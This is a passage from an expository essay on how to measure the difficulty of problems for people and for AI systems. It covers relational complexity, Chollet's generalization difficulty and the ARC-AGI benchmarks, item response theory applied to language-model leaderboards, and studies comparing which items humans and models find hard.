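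Formula length also depends on the choice of language. If the language includes a connective for "one or the other but not both", the formula for parity shrinks from ten terms to three and becomes shorter than some formulas for the middle types. Such changes are consistent with the invariance theorem, and with concepts this small they are enough to reverse the order. The fact that people find parity hardest is therefore evidence about both parity and the language they think in.

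### Who decides what counts as a variable?

Relational complexity has a similar problem, because the count depends on how the researcher describes the solver's strategy. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player may have to move the smallest disc to peg B in order to move the second disc to peg C. Halford and colleagues count four variables here, two discs and two destinations. By the same reasoning, planning the first move takes six variables with three discs and eight with four, which should be impossible.

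People do solve these puzzles. Halford and colleagues explain that a player can treat all the smaller discs as one pyramid, plan where it should go, and only then work out how to move it. This brings the number of variables back to four. The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone objected that the theory has no explicit rules for when chunking and segmentation occur, which makes them "theoretical loopholes" for explaining away failed predictions. Sweller made the related objection that nobody can count the variables without knowing what a particular person has already chunked, and that the isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi vary greatly in difficulty despite having the same logical structure.

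In their reply to the commentators, Halford and colleagues say that isomorphs needn't have the same relational complexity, because people may use different steps to solve them. The count applies to the steps people actually use, which researchers must establish independently before making a prediction. They also have a test for whether a relation can be split up.

Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. One table can list who played each game and another where each game was played, and joining them recovers the original facts. If Mark also played soccer at the school, the joined tables imply that John did too, which isn't among the facts. No other way of splitting the facts into two such tables works either, so reasoning about them correctly requires relating person, game and place together.

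This part of the theory seems to be about the task, since whether the tables recover the facts doesn't depend on who joins them. It also led to a successful prediction that earlier theories hadn't made. Putting three people in order from two statements, such as "Tom is smarter than John" and "John is smarter than Stan", fails the same test, so combining the statements should impose a heavy load. Maybery, Bain and Halford checked this in 1986 by having adults say "beep" when they heard a tone during the task. The adults responded more slowly while combining the second statement with the first, but not when the statements had nobody in common.

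The answer to Pascual-Leone is therefore convincing for unfamiliar relations that people can't split into simpler ones, such as statistical interactions. It's weaker for familiar tasks and long puzzles. Researchers have to study how people solve these before they can measure their relational complexity, so they can't use it to predict difficulty in advance.

The count can also depend on which other questions belong to the task. Halford and colleagues compare a set of equations such as *x* + 4 = 7 and *x* + 3 = 8 with a set in which the number added is always 1. They count three variables in the first set and two in the second, because a number that never changes isn't a variable. The equation *x* + 1 = 7 could belong to either kind of set, so its relational complexity is undefined until the other questions are specified.

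### Do machines have such a limit?

Halford and colleagues tried to explain the human limit with a neural network that stores relations by multiplying the numbers that represent their parts. The number of units it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. If 16 numbers represent each part, a relation with three variables takes about 65,000 units, one with four takes about a million, and one with five takes about 17 million. The network degrades gradually as it loses units. A four-variable version could still tell stored facts from false ones after losing 93.75% of its units, which left only as many as a three-variable relation normally needs.

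In this model, the limit is four variables because that is how many fit in the available units. A network 16 times as large could handle one more. The limit may not apply to other designs. Tony Plate, who developed a rival kind of network, commented that his design needs space only for the relations it stores, not for every possible combination. Halford and colleagues answered that such networks lack some human abilities, such as replacing a whole relation with a simpler chunk.

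Modern transformers show no sign of a four-variable limit. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers mostly on answers without written steps, and the models eventually learned the parity of 11 or 12 bits, which depends on every bit. Written steps help such models with longer strings, as segmentation helps people. But the models struggle to learn the rule from examples, whereas a person who fails at a five-way interaction may understand the question and still be unable to keep all the parts in mind.

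The number of variables in a problem's hardest step could still predict which problems language models get wrong when they have to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Latin squares would be a good test, because experimenters can make the hardest step more complex without adding steps. If accuracy fell at four variables in both small and large models, that would be surprising evidence that they share a limit with people. If accuracy fell at higher numbers of variables in larger models, relational complexity might still rank the problems correctly, but the human limit would not predict where a given model fails.

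## Generalization difficulty, priors and experience

The number of variables a problem has for a person depends on what that person already knows. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) builds this kind of dependence into a formal definition of intelligence. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that a high score at chess is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because its developers can raise its skill with built-in knowledge or training data. A fair measure has to account for both, and for generalization difficulty, his term for how far the test goes beyond the training.

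### The definitions

In this framework, a task presents situations and scores the responses. In chess, a situation is a position and a response is a move. During training, the learner responds to a sequence of situations and gets feedback. These situations, responses and feedback make up the curriculum. The learner then produces a fixed program, which responds to new situations without the learner's help. The program solves the task if its average score reaches a skill threshold chosen by whoever sets the test.

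Generalization difficulty compares two programs. Sol is the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Chollet writes *H*(*s*) for the Kolmogorov complexity of *s*, and *H*(*s* | *t*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when it can read *t* for free. Then

$$GD = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{TrainSol})}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}.$$

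Generalization difficulty is the share of the evaluation solution that the training solution does not supply. Chollet defines it in words as the share that the training solution does explain, but his formula and the rest of his discussion fit only the missing share. The value is 0 if the shortest program that fits the training data also passes the evaluation, and close to 1 if that program is no help with the evaluation.

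In an example from Chollet, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that a learner has to keep information that looks useless during training, which the shortest program leaves out. On this view, a learner that always picks the simplest rule can do well only on tasks with zero generalization difficulty.

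The remaining quantities involve the learner. Let $L_0$ be its initial state, $L_t$ its state at training step *t*, and $d_t$ the data it receives at that step. Its priors are the share of the evaluation solution that it has before training:

$$P = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol}) - H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid L_0)}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}.$$

Its experience is the relevant information, new to the learner, that it receives over all the steps:

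$$E = \frac{1}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}\sum_t \left[H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid L_t) - H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid L_t, d_t)\right].$$

Finally, developer-aware generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when both the training solution and the learner's initial state are available:

$$GD_L = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{TrainSol}, L_0)}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}.$$

Each task a learner solves raises the learner's intelligence score in proportion to $GD_L/(P+E)$. Chollet weights this ratio by the skill threshold, the value someone places on the task and the probability of each successful curriculum, then averages over the tasks in a chosen range. This makes intelligence the rate at which a learner turns priors and experience into skill at new things. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this rate, but the account of difficulty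 doesn't depend on whether it does.

### Two learners, one task

Suppose the evaluation solution is 100 bits long and the training solution supplies 70 of them, so generalization difficulty is 0.3. For simplicity, suppose also that the training data contain no relevant information beyond those 70 bits, and that the sizes of separate pieces of information can be added.

Training leaves out 30 bits of the solution. Learner A starts with 20 bits of the solution, including 10 of the missing 30. Learner B starts with 60 bits, including 25 of the missing 30.

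| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Experience | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Developer-aware generalization difficulty | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A gets 60 new bits from training and has to come up with the last 20 unaided, while B gets 35 and has to come up with only 5. If both solve the task, A earns almost five times as much credit. If A had to see everything twice to learn it, its experience would double to 1.2 and its credit would fall to 0.14.

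The length of 100 bits depends only on the task and the skill threshold. The generalization difficulty of 0.3 also depends on the curriculum, and everything in the table depends on the learner as well. The amount a learner knows beforehand alone doesn't determine how hard the task will be for it. A third learner might start with 60 bits, as B does, but if the training also supplies all of those bits, it would still lack 30 at the end, six times as many as B.

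A learner that stores the whole solution has priors of 1 and a developer-aware difficulty of 0, so it gets no credit for solving the task. Scoring it this way is a good answer to the lookup-table argument.

### How much of this belongs to the task?

Plain generalization difficulty comes closest to being intrinsic, since its formula has no term for the learner. But it is a property of the task and its training material together. Suppose the task is to label four-digit binary strings with their first digit. Generalization difficulty is 0 with varied examples and close to 1 if every example starts with 0, because the rule "always answer 0" fits those examples but contributes almost nothing to the solution.

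Chollet points out that in many tasks the learner helps determine its own training material. A child who presses every button on a new toy gets better data than one who keeps pressing the first. In such tasks the formula depends on the learner, though it appears not to, because it includes a curriculum that the learner partly created.

These quantities are built from Kolmogorov complexities, so nobody can compute them, and they vary with the reference machine. Even a limited shift in length can change a ratio a lot. If changing machines can shift each length by up to 50 bits, the 100 and 30 bits in the example could become 70 and 70, which would raise generalization difficulty from 0.3 to 1, or 100 and 0, which would lower it to 0.

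A ratio also doesn't show how much work remains. A 10-bit solution with 5 bits missing has a generalization difficulty of 0.5, while a 1,000-bit solution with 300 bits missing has a lower difficulty of 0.3. But trying every possibility for the missing bits takes at most 32 attempts for the first solution and about 10⁹⁰ for the second.

Parity is a more serious problem for the measure. Given enough random examples, the shortest program that fits the parity of three hidden bits among 50 is the parity rule itself. The task therefore has zero generalization difficulty, yet a network trained by gradient descent can spend most of its training at 50% accuracy. The formula measures how far the shortest program that fits the training data falls short of solving the task, but leaves out the work of finding that program. Chollet notes that the definition could be extended to include computing time and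 energy.

### Core knowledge

Chollet accepts that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge is impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. To describe human priors, he relies on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the assumptions humans are born with. It has four parts: objects hold together and persist, some things are agents with goals, small numbers can be compared and added, and space has a basic geometry. A fair test would require no other prior knowledge, which rules out language, arrows and chess.

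Psychologists haven't settled the exact list of innate priors, as Chollet concedes. Another problem is that adults bring much more to such a test than an infant's knowledge, including years of experience with puzzles and screens. Even if the designer makes this experience unnecessary, it's hard to keep it from helping.

Under Chollet's rule, a machine should not take the test if it has more extensive priors than the test assumes, and it is at a disadvantage if it has fewer. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude every large language model, since these models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing before the test.

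### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a diagonal line that bounces off obstacles. The solver has three attempts to draw the right output for a new grid. Chollet kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. To check that people could do the puzzles, three people with high IQs tried them separately, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them.

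The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but its rules involve more steps and interact more. The Foundation tested the puzzles on over 400 untrained people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for the first version and 300 seconds for the second.

Machines made slow progress on the first version. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, systems that briefly retrained themselves on each puzzle's examples reached 53.5%. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation.

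Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was faster. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics cards. In that entry, several copies of a language model separately wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another step checked and revised their answers.

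Systems that start with very little knowledge are more informative about what the puzzles require. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC, which has no prior training and looks for a compact description of each puzzle, solves roughly 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules using hand-written detectors based on core knowledge, and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each.

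So core knowledge and a search that uses little compute are enough to solve some of the puzzles. The rest need either more knowledge or better search, and these scores don't show which. Like human solving times, the scores indicate that the second version is harder. But this compares only averages over two sets, one of which the designer meant to be harder, so people and programs may still rank individual puzzles differently.

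### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of things like keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that a million random actions would not get past any level after the first. A game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level the first time they saw it.

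Scores depend on the number of actions a solver takes, which *ARC-AGI-3* treats as a common measure of how efficiently people and machines learn. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels carry more weight and that the penalty for using more actions than people do is quadratic, so a solver that takes twice as many gets a quarter of the credit for that level. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score. The action count only roughly measures experience in Chollet's sense, because one action may reveal a rule while the next reveals nothing. Solvers also choose their own actions, so each may have a different curriculum.

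At first, the leading models failed almost completely. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% in May. By July, the best verified score had reached 7.78%, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9% on games the public had not seen.

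In one near-perfect run, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. The Foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve.

Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while the Foundation paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed. Astra needed less experience than people but cost far more, so whether the games were easier for Astra or for people depends on whether difficulty is measured in experience or money.

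The software around a model matters as much as the model. In the standard setup, only the notes a model writes carry over from one move to the next. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

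Faisal gives the figures for the two newer models and reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%. On the 25 public games, Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what the model has seen, and then use the program to plan. They reran games with low scores and kept the better result, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

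Similarly, people found the monster puzzles easier when they could move pieces on a screen. A game has no single difficulty "for Astra" until someone specifies what Astra can remember between moves.

### When hard items become easy

ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years. Twenty-one months after its release, ARC-AGI-2 had a winning score above 90%, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months. The puzzles and their shortest solutions didn't change. In Chollet's terms, either the new models had better priors or they made better use of the same information.

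There is direct evidence for better priors on the first two versions. In a test described in *ARC-AGI-3*, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or of colours, but its reasoning referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC assigns to them. The Foundation believes that training on huge numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps unintentionally, has given leading models much of what they need. If so, developer-aware generalization difficulty fell while plain generalization difficulty stayed the same.

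Better priors are unlikely to fully explain the improvement on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when it could keep its reasoning between moves, even though its priors were the same. Its main obstacle in the standard setup was therefore memory. Nobody can calculate the priors of a model like Astra, so it is unknown how much of the improvement since March came from training on similar games.

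Human scores stayed the same partly because of how the Foundation defined them. The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so a typical person may well fail some games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. The testers were also new to the games, while each generation of models has had more training than the last. People who practised on thousands of similar games might improve too. Chollet didn't expect practice to help people on the first version, but said someone should test this.

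A rapid rise in scores is compatible with intrinsic difficulty, because solvers can improve while the task stays equally hard. Evidence counts against a single ordering of tasks by difficulty only if it shows that different solvers find different tasks hard, and the ARC tests showed this when they came out. In *ARC Prize 2025*, the Foundation describes its aim as tests that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". In the spring of 2026, it could still find games that ordinary people finished in minutes but that defeated models capable of writing complex software. By September, those games no longer separated people from the best models. They had shown a difference between people and the AI systems of that spring, which is a much weaker finding than a lasting difference between people and machines.

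### Does the formalism do any work?

Hernández-Orallo objects that Chollet's formalism "plays no operative role in the test", ARC. People design most ARC items by hand, and the ARC Prize Foundation judges their difficulty by how well human testers do on them. In Hernández-Orallo's own C-test, the difficulty of each item is calculated in bits.

Chollet had already conceded much of this in 2019. The paper lists the lack of any measure of generalization difficulty among the test's weaknesses, and proposes estimating that difficulty from the performance of many people. The next step would be to check whether those estimates correlate with an approximation of the formula. A strong correlation would be good evidence that the formula predicts difficulty for people. It wouldn't show that the same numbers apply to solvers with other priors, and the developer-aware version of the formula gives reason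 to doubt that they do.

Chollet says the framework's main value is the change of perspective it brings, and several features of ARC do follow from it: unfamiliar puzzles, very few examples and an explicit list of priors. The items were also designed by hand, because a solver that worked out the program behind a set of generated items could solve all of them. This is a reasonable defence of ARC as a test of learning ability, but it doesn't provide a scale of difficulty, because a designer can try to hold priors constant without being able to measure them.

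ARC-AGI-3 does make some use of description length. Its designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Taken literally, this is a very lenient check. Suppose the shortest solution to each game is 100 lines long. A program that solves both also solves each one, so it can't be shorter than 100 lines, which is exactly half of 200, and it can be that short only if the second game requires nothing that the first doesn't. Chollet's paper defines the generalization difficulty of one task relative to another, and among shortest solutions the check would reject only pairs for which that value is zero. Real solutions are rarely the shortest possible, so in practice the check may also catch some games that are slightly less alike.

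## Difficulty estimated from who succeeds

The ARC Prize Foundation used human testers to judge how hard its puzzles were, much as schools judge exam questions by how many pupils get them wrong. But a failure rate depends on the pupils as well as the question. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, tries to separate the two. Analysts start with a table of which questions, or items, each solver got right and wrong, and use it to estimate each solver's ability and each item's difficulty.

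### The Rasch model

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed the simplest of these models while working on a practical problem, described in his *On Specific Objectivity*. In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how 125 former pupils with serious reading difficulties had progressed at school. Their schools had tested them repeatedly, but with harder texts as they improved. A pupil who made as many mistakes as the year before might therefore have become a much better reader. To measure progress, Rasch had to know how much harder one text was than another, regardless of who read them.

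For items with right and wrong answers, he set out the model in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961). In today's notation, a solver of ability θ gets an item of difficulty *b* right with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit more ability raises that to 73%, and two units to 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of them, and the scale has no natural zero.

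Rasch wanted the comparison between two items not to depend on which people had attempted them, and his model has this property. If two items have difficulties 0 and 1, a solver of ability 0 has a 36.6% chance of getting only the easier one right and a 13.4% chance of getting only the harder one right. For a solver of ability 3, the chances are 11.4% and 4.2%. The ratio is 2.72 both times. In general, it is *e* to the power of the difference in difficulty, because the solver's ability cancels out. A strong class and a weak class should therefore give the same estimate of how far apart two items are, apart from chance, if the estimate uses only the solvers who got exactly one of them right.

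Rasch didn't see the importance of this at once. In 1959 he explained a similar model of reading speed to the economist Ragnar Frisch, who kept remarking how interesting it was that the term for the person had dropped out of the equation. Rasch took some days to work out why this struck Frisch so much.

### Solver-independence as a hypothesis

The cancellation is a theorem about the model and may not hold for real solvers. Rasch claimed it only for a given class of people and items, and only "when applicable". We can test whether difficulty is independent of the solver by estimating the items' difficulties from two different groups and checking whether the differences between items stay the same.

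Rasch ran a check of this kind on about 500 schoolchildren. If the texts had fixed relative difficulties, then children who made more mistakes overall should have made proportionally more on each text. He reports that the data "passed beautifully".

Statisticians disagree about what to do when test data don't fit a model. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, distinguishes a prescriptive school, which follows Rasch, from a descriptive one. The prescriptive school treats the model as a standard for tests to meet and tends to revise or drop items that don't fit, while the descriptive school changes the model. Dropping items can produce a test whose difficulties hardly depend on the solver, but this is partly because the items whose relative difficulty varied between solvers are gone, so the test is poor evidence about questions in general.

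For language models, the evidence is mixed. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used the answers of 1,000 open models to estimate the difficulty of all 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When they split the models into two random halves, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992, so random error was small. When they compared 99 early models with 606 more recent ones, the correlation fell to 0.832. The small size of the early group explains little of the drop, since measurement error alone would have lowered the correlation only to 0.967. The order of difficulty was therefore largely the same for both generations, but it depended partly on which generation was tested.

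### Items that swap places

The Rasch model assumes that extra ability helps equally on every item. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each item a slope *a*, also called its discrimination:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Suppose item A has difficulty 0 and slope 0.5, and item B has difficulty 0.5 and slope 2. A might be a vaguely worded question where ability helps only a little, and B might be a problem that is easy for anyone who knows the right method.

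| Ability | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 5% |
| 0.67 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% |

Task B is much harder than task A for weak solvers, but A is harder for strong solvers. The difficulty values don't establish which task is harder overall, since *b* is only the ability at which half of attempts succeed.

In this model, any two items with different slopes swap places in the difficulty ordering at some ability, so one ordering holds for all conceivable abilities only if the slopes are equal. But the swap may happen at an ability that no solver has. If one item has slope 1 and difficulty 0, and another has slope 1.1 and difficulty 2, they swap at an ability of 22, where practically every attempt at either item succeeds. Whether one ordering is good enough depends on how much the slopes vary and how widely the solvers' abilities are spread.

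Multiple-choice tests often need a third parameter, because a solver who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. This parameter raises the formula's minimum probability of success from zero to the guessing rate.

### Equal ability, different results

In the two-parameter model, a solver's chance of getting a given item right still depends only on their ability. An item shows differential item functioning if equally able solvers from two groups have different chances of getting it right. For example, a maths problem about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who don't follow cricket than for pupils who do, even if they are equally good at maths. To find such items, analysts sort solvers into bands by ability, usually using their total scores, and compare the groups within each band. A difference between groups in the same band is the standard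 sign that an item's difficulty is relative to a group.

The method can detect only uneven shifts in difficulty. If every item were harder for one group by the same amount, the results would look as if that group were less able, and no items would be flagged. Analysts therefore have to assume that some items, called anchors, have the same difficulty for each group.

Paquin and Jain compared families of language models in this way, with Llama models as the reference group. They flagged 30% of MMLU questions for the Yi family, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. These shares are high for such similar solvers. However, many of the 1,000 models are copies or variants of a few originals, so one original's quirk can look like a trait of its family.

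Paquin and Jain also estimated two abilities for each model, one for science and mathematics subjects and one for the rest, and these correlated at 0.965. So a single ability comes close to describing how well a model does overall, even though the difficulty of many individual questions differs between model families. Over thousands of questions, these differences largely average out.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* uses the same method to compare human learners with six chatbots. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a language model answered a 14-item questionnaire while playing human characters. Relative to the other items, two items on scanning for malware were 1.8 units harder for the model than for people.

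A defender of intrinsic difficulty can reply that the cricket problem tests two abilities, mathematics and knowledge of cricket. If the model included enough abilities, each item's demands might be the same for everyone. Those demands would then be a property of the item, but the item would have a list of demands instead of one difficulty, so two solvers with different strengths could still rank the same items differently.

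### What counts as the same item

An item's difficulty can change with its wording, even when the solvers are the same. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 language models 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. They fitted a Rasch model for each language and compared the difficulty rankings. The correlation between two languages averaged 0.50. It was 0.72 for German and Russian but only 0.19 for French and Telugu, although the sums and answers were the same. Part of a problem's measured difficulty evidently came from reading it in a given language or coping with a poor translation.

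Rewording has similar effects within English. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024), in *TaskEval*, wrote 18 prompts for each of a set of programming tasks and gave them to five models. All five solved one database task with its original prompt, which included an example that nearly gave the answer, but the task's difficulty over the 18 new prompts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. On another task, checking whether a list was sorted, all five failed with the original prompt, but the difficulty over the new prompts was only 0.17. The original phrase "more than 1 duplicate" had caused the failures, and "more than twice" worked better. Five models are very few for estimating difficulty, but the examples show that a single prompt can misrepresent how difficult a task is.

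### Labels from people and labels from models

AI researchers use these methods to label test questions by difficulty. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) labels six collections of questions. The labels for competition mathematics, programming contests and chess puzzles come from human results. The labels for school maths problems, science questions and common-sense puzzles come from the results of thousands of language models.

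The difficulty ratings for the chess puzzles and programming contests come from Glicko-2, a refinement of the Elo system used to rate chess players. Glicko-2 treats each attempt as a game between solver and problem, so a problem's rating rises when a solver fails it. Elo's formula for the chance of winning is the Rasch formula in different units, with 400 rating points equal to about 2.3 units on the Rasch ability scale. Glicko-2 also tracks how uncertain each rating is and how players change over time.

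The labels all use the same format, but their meaning varies. A high label on a chess puzzle means that people tend to fail it, while a high label on a science question means that language models do. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), Ding's group also searched for a subset of models whose rankings best matched human judgments of difficulty. If so, agreement between those labels and human opinion is no evidence that people and models find the same things hard, because the researchers chose the models for that agreement.

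Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty from language models' results, without human ratings. For each of six datasets, they fitted the Rasch model to existing results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models, then sorted the questions into ten groups from easiest to hardest. Newer models from the Qwen3 family, whose results were not used in the sorting, did worse on each harder group. The groups therefore predict failure for new solvers from at least one family, though that family is much like the models used to create the groups.

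They then trained models on one group of questions at a time. Training helped most on groups close in difficulty and less on distant ones, where it sometimes made a model perform worse than before. Questions of similar difficulty for language models seem to have something in common that a model can learn.

Simple counts don't capture difficulty. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in one collection of maths problems and at −0.08 in another. The correlation for answer length ranged from 0.56 in the second maths collection to −0.28 in a set of harder MMLU-style questions.

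### Predicting the difficulty of new items

A new item has no results from which to estimate its difficulty. In *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed, Falcón and colleagues (2022) estimate the difficulty of existing items from the results of many AI systems, then train an ordinary regression model to predict those estimates from the items' features. The model can then estimate the difficulty of new items. They applied the method in fields from classification to automated reasoning, to help tell whether a system failed because an item was hard or for some other reason.

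How well a question's text predicts its difficulty depends on the items. For MMLU, Paquin and Jain predicted difficulty from nine features of the text, such as the depth of its grammar and the rarity of its words. These features explained only about 3% of the variation in difficulty between questions the predictor had not seen. A small language model that turned the question and its answer options into numbers explained 13%, about as much as the subject alone. A stronger predictor might do better, but simple features of the text capture very little of what makes these questions hard. Predicted difficulty is also still relative to the solvers whose results were used to train the predictor.

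### Epoch's index

The research group Epoch AI applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Old and new models have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks, and Rasch had the same problem with his readers. Epoch uses models that have been tested on several benchmarks to work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the research paper behind the index, uses the scale to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

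A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Temperature scales can be fixed the same way, by the freezing and boiling points of water, and this makes the numbers no less objective. But all the solvers are AI models, so the numbers rank benchmarks by how hard they are for AI models. Converting them into the time a person would need requires further assumptions.

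Two real benchmarks in the index also swap places, with ARC-AGI harder than WeirdML for weaker models but easier for stronger ones. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

### Unsolved items

If every solver fails an item, we know that it is hard for them but not how hard. Suppose 100 solvers of ability 0 all fail it. Under the Rasch model, the probability of this result is 51% if the item's difficulty is 5 and 99.5% if it is 10. The probability keeps rising with difficulty, so the best estimate is infinite. Some programs still report a finite number, but it depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. Refuting the Jacobian conjecture would have had no finite estimate for 87 years for this reason.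 C-test ONE avoids the problem by calculating difficulty from the item.

Items that everyone solves have the same problem in reverse. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) warns that estimates become unreliable when simulated test-takers are too alike, especially for easy items that nearly all of them get right. Epoch leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, and slightly adjusts scores of exactly 0% or 100% because its formula can't handle them.

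### Changing populations

Estimated difficulties can also change when the mix of solvers changes, even if the items and the individual solvers stay the same. If half the models on a leaderboard have an ability of −1 and half have an ability of 2, the average success rates on items A and B in the table above are 55% and 50%, so A looks easier. If more models with an ability of 2 join until they make up three quarters of the list, the rates become 64% and 73%, and B looks easier. When every solver attempts every item, the Rasch model ranks items by how many solvers get them right, so it would also reverse the order of A and B, whereas a two-parameter model that fits the data would not.

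When the solvers are people, examiners can specify a population, such as all 15-year-olds in Denmark. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a 2024 tutorial, points out that populations of AI systems are often arbitrary and change quickly, and that the measured ability of one system then depends on the abilities of the others. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models came from a public leaderboard where anyone could add another variant of a popular model, and they covered only 50 combinations of original family and size.

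Human samples can be arbitrary too. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that the human baselines for AI tests often come from a narrow group, and propose estimating item difficulty for the world population. Difficulty would still depend on the solvers, but the estimate would specify who they are, and the world population changes far more slowly than the set of models on a leaderboard.

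## How far people and AI systems agree on what is difficult

If people and AI systems find different items hard, a difficulty scale estimated from both together would depend on the proportion of each. Several studies have compared the two groups on the same items. Their results range from close agreement to a reversed ordering, and one study found both.

### Agreement within puzzle families, reversal between them

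Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 small puzzles to 104 American adults and to three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. There were 20 puzzles in each of five families:

- Arithmetic: make 24 from four numbers. With 3, 4, 6 and 8, for example, (8 − 6) × 3 × 4 works.
- Maze: find a shortest path across a grid.
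- Rooks: place tokens on a board with forbidden squares so that no two share a row or column.
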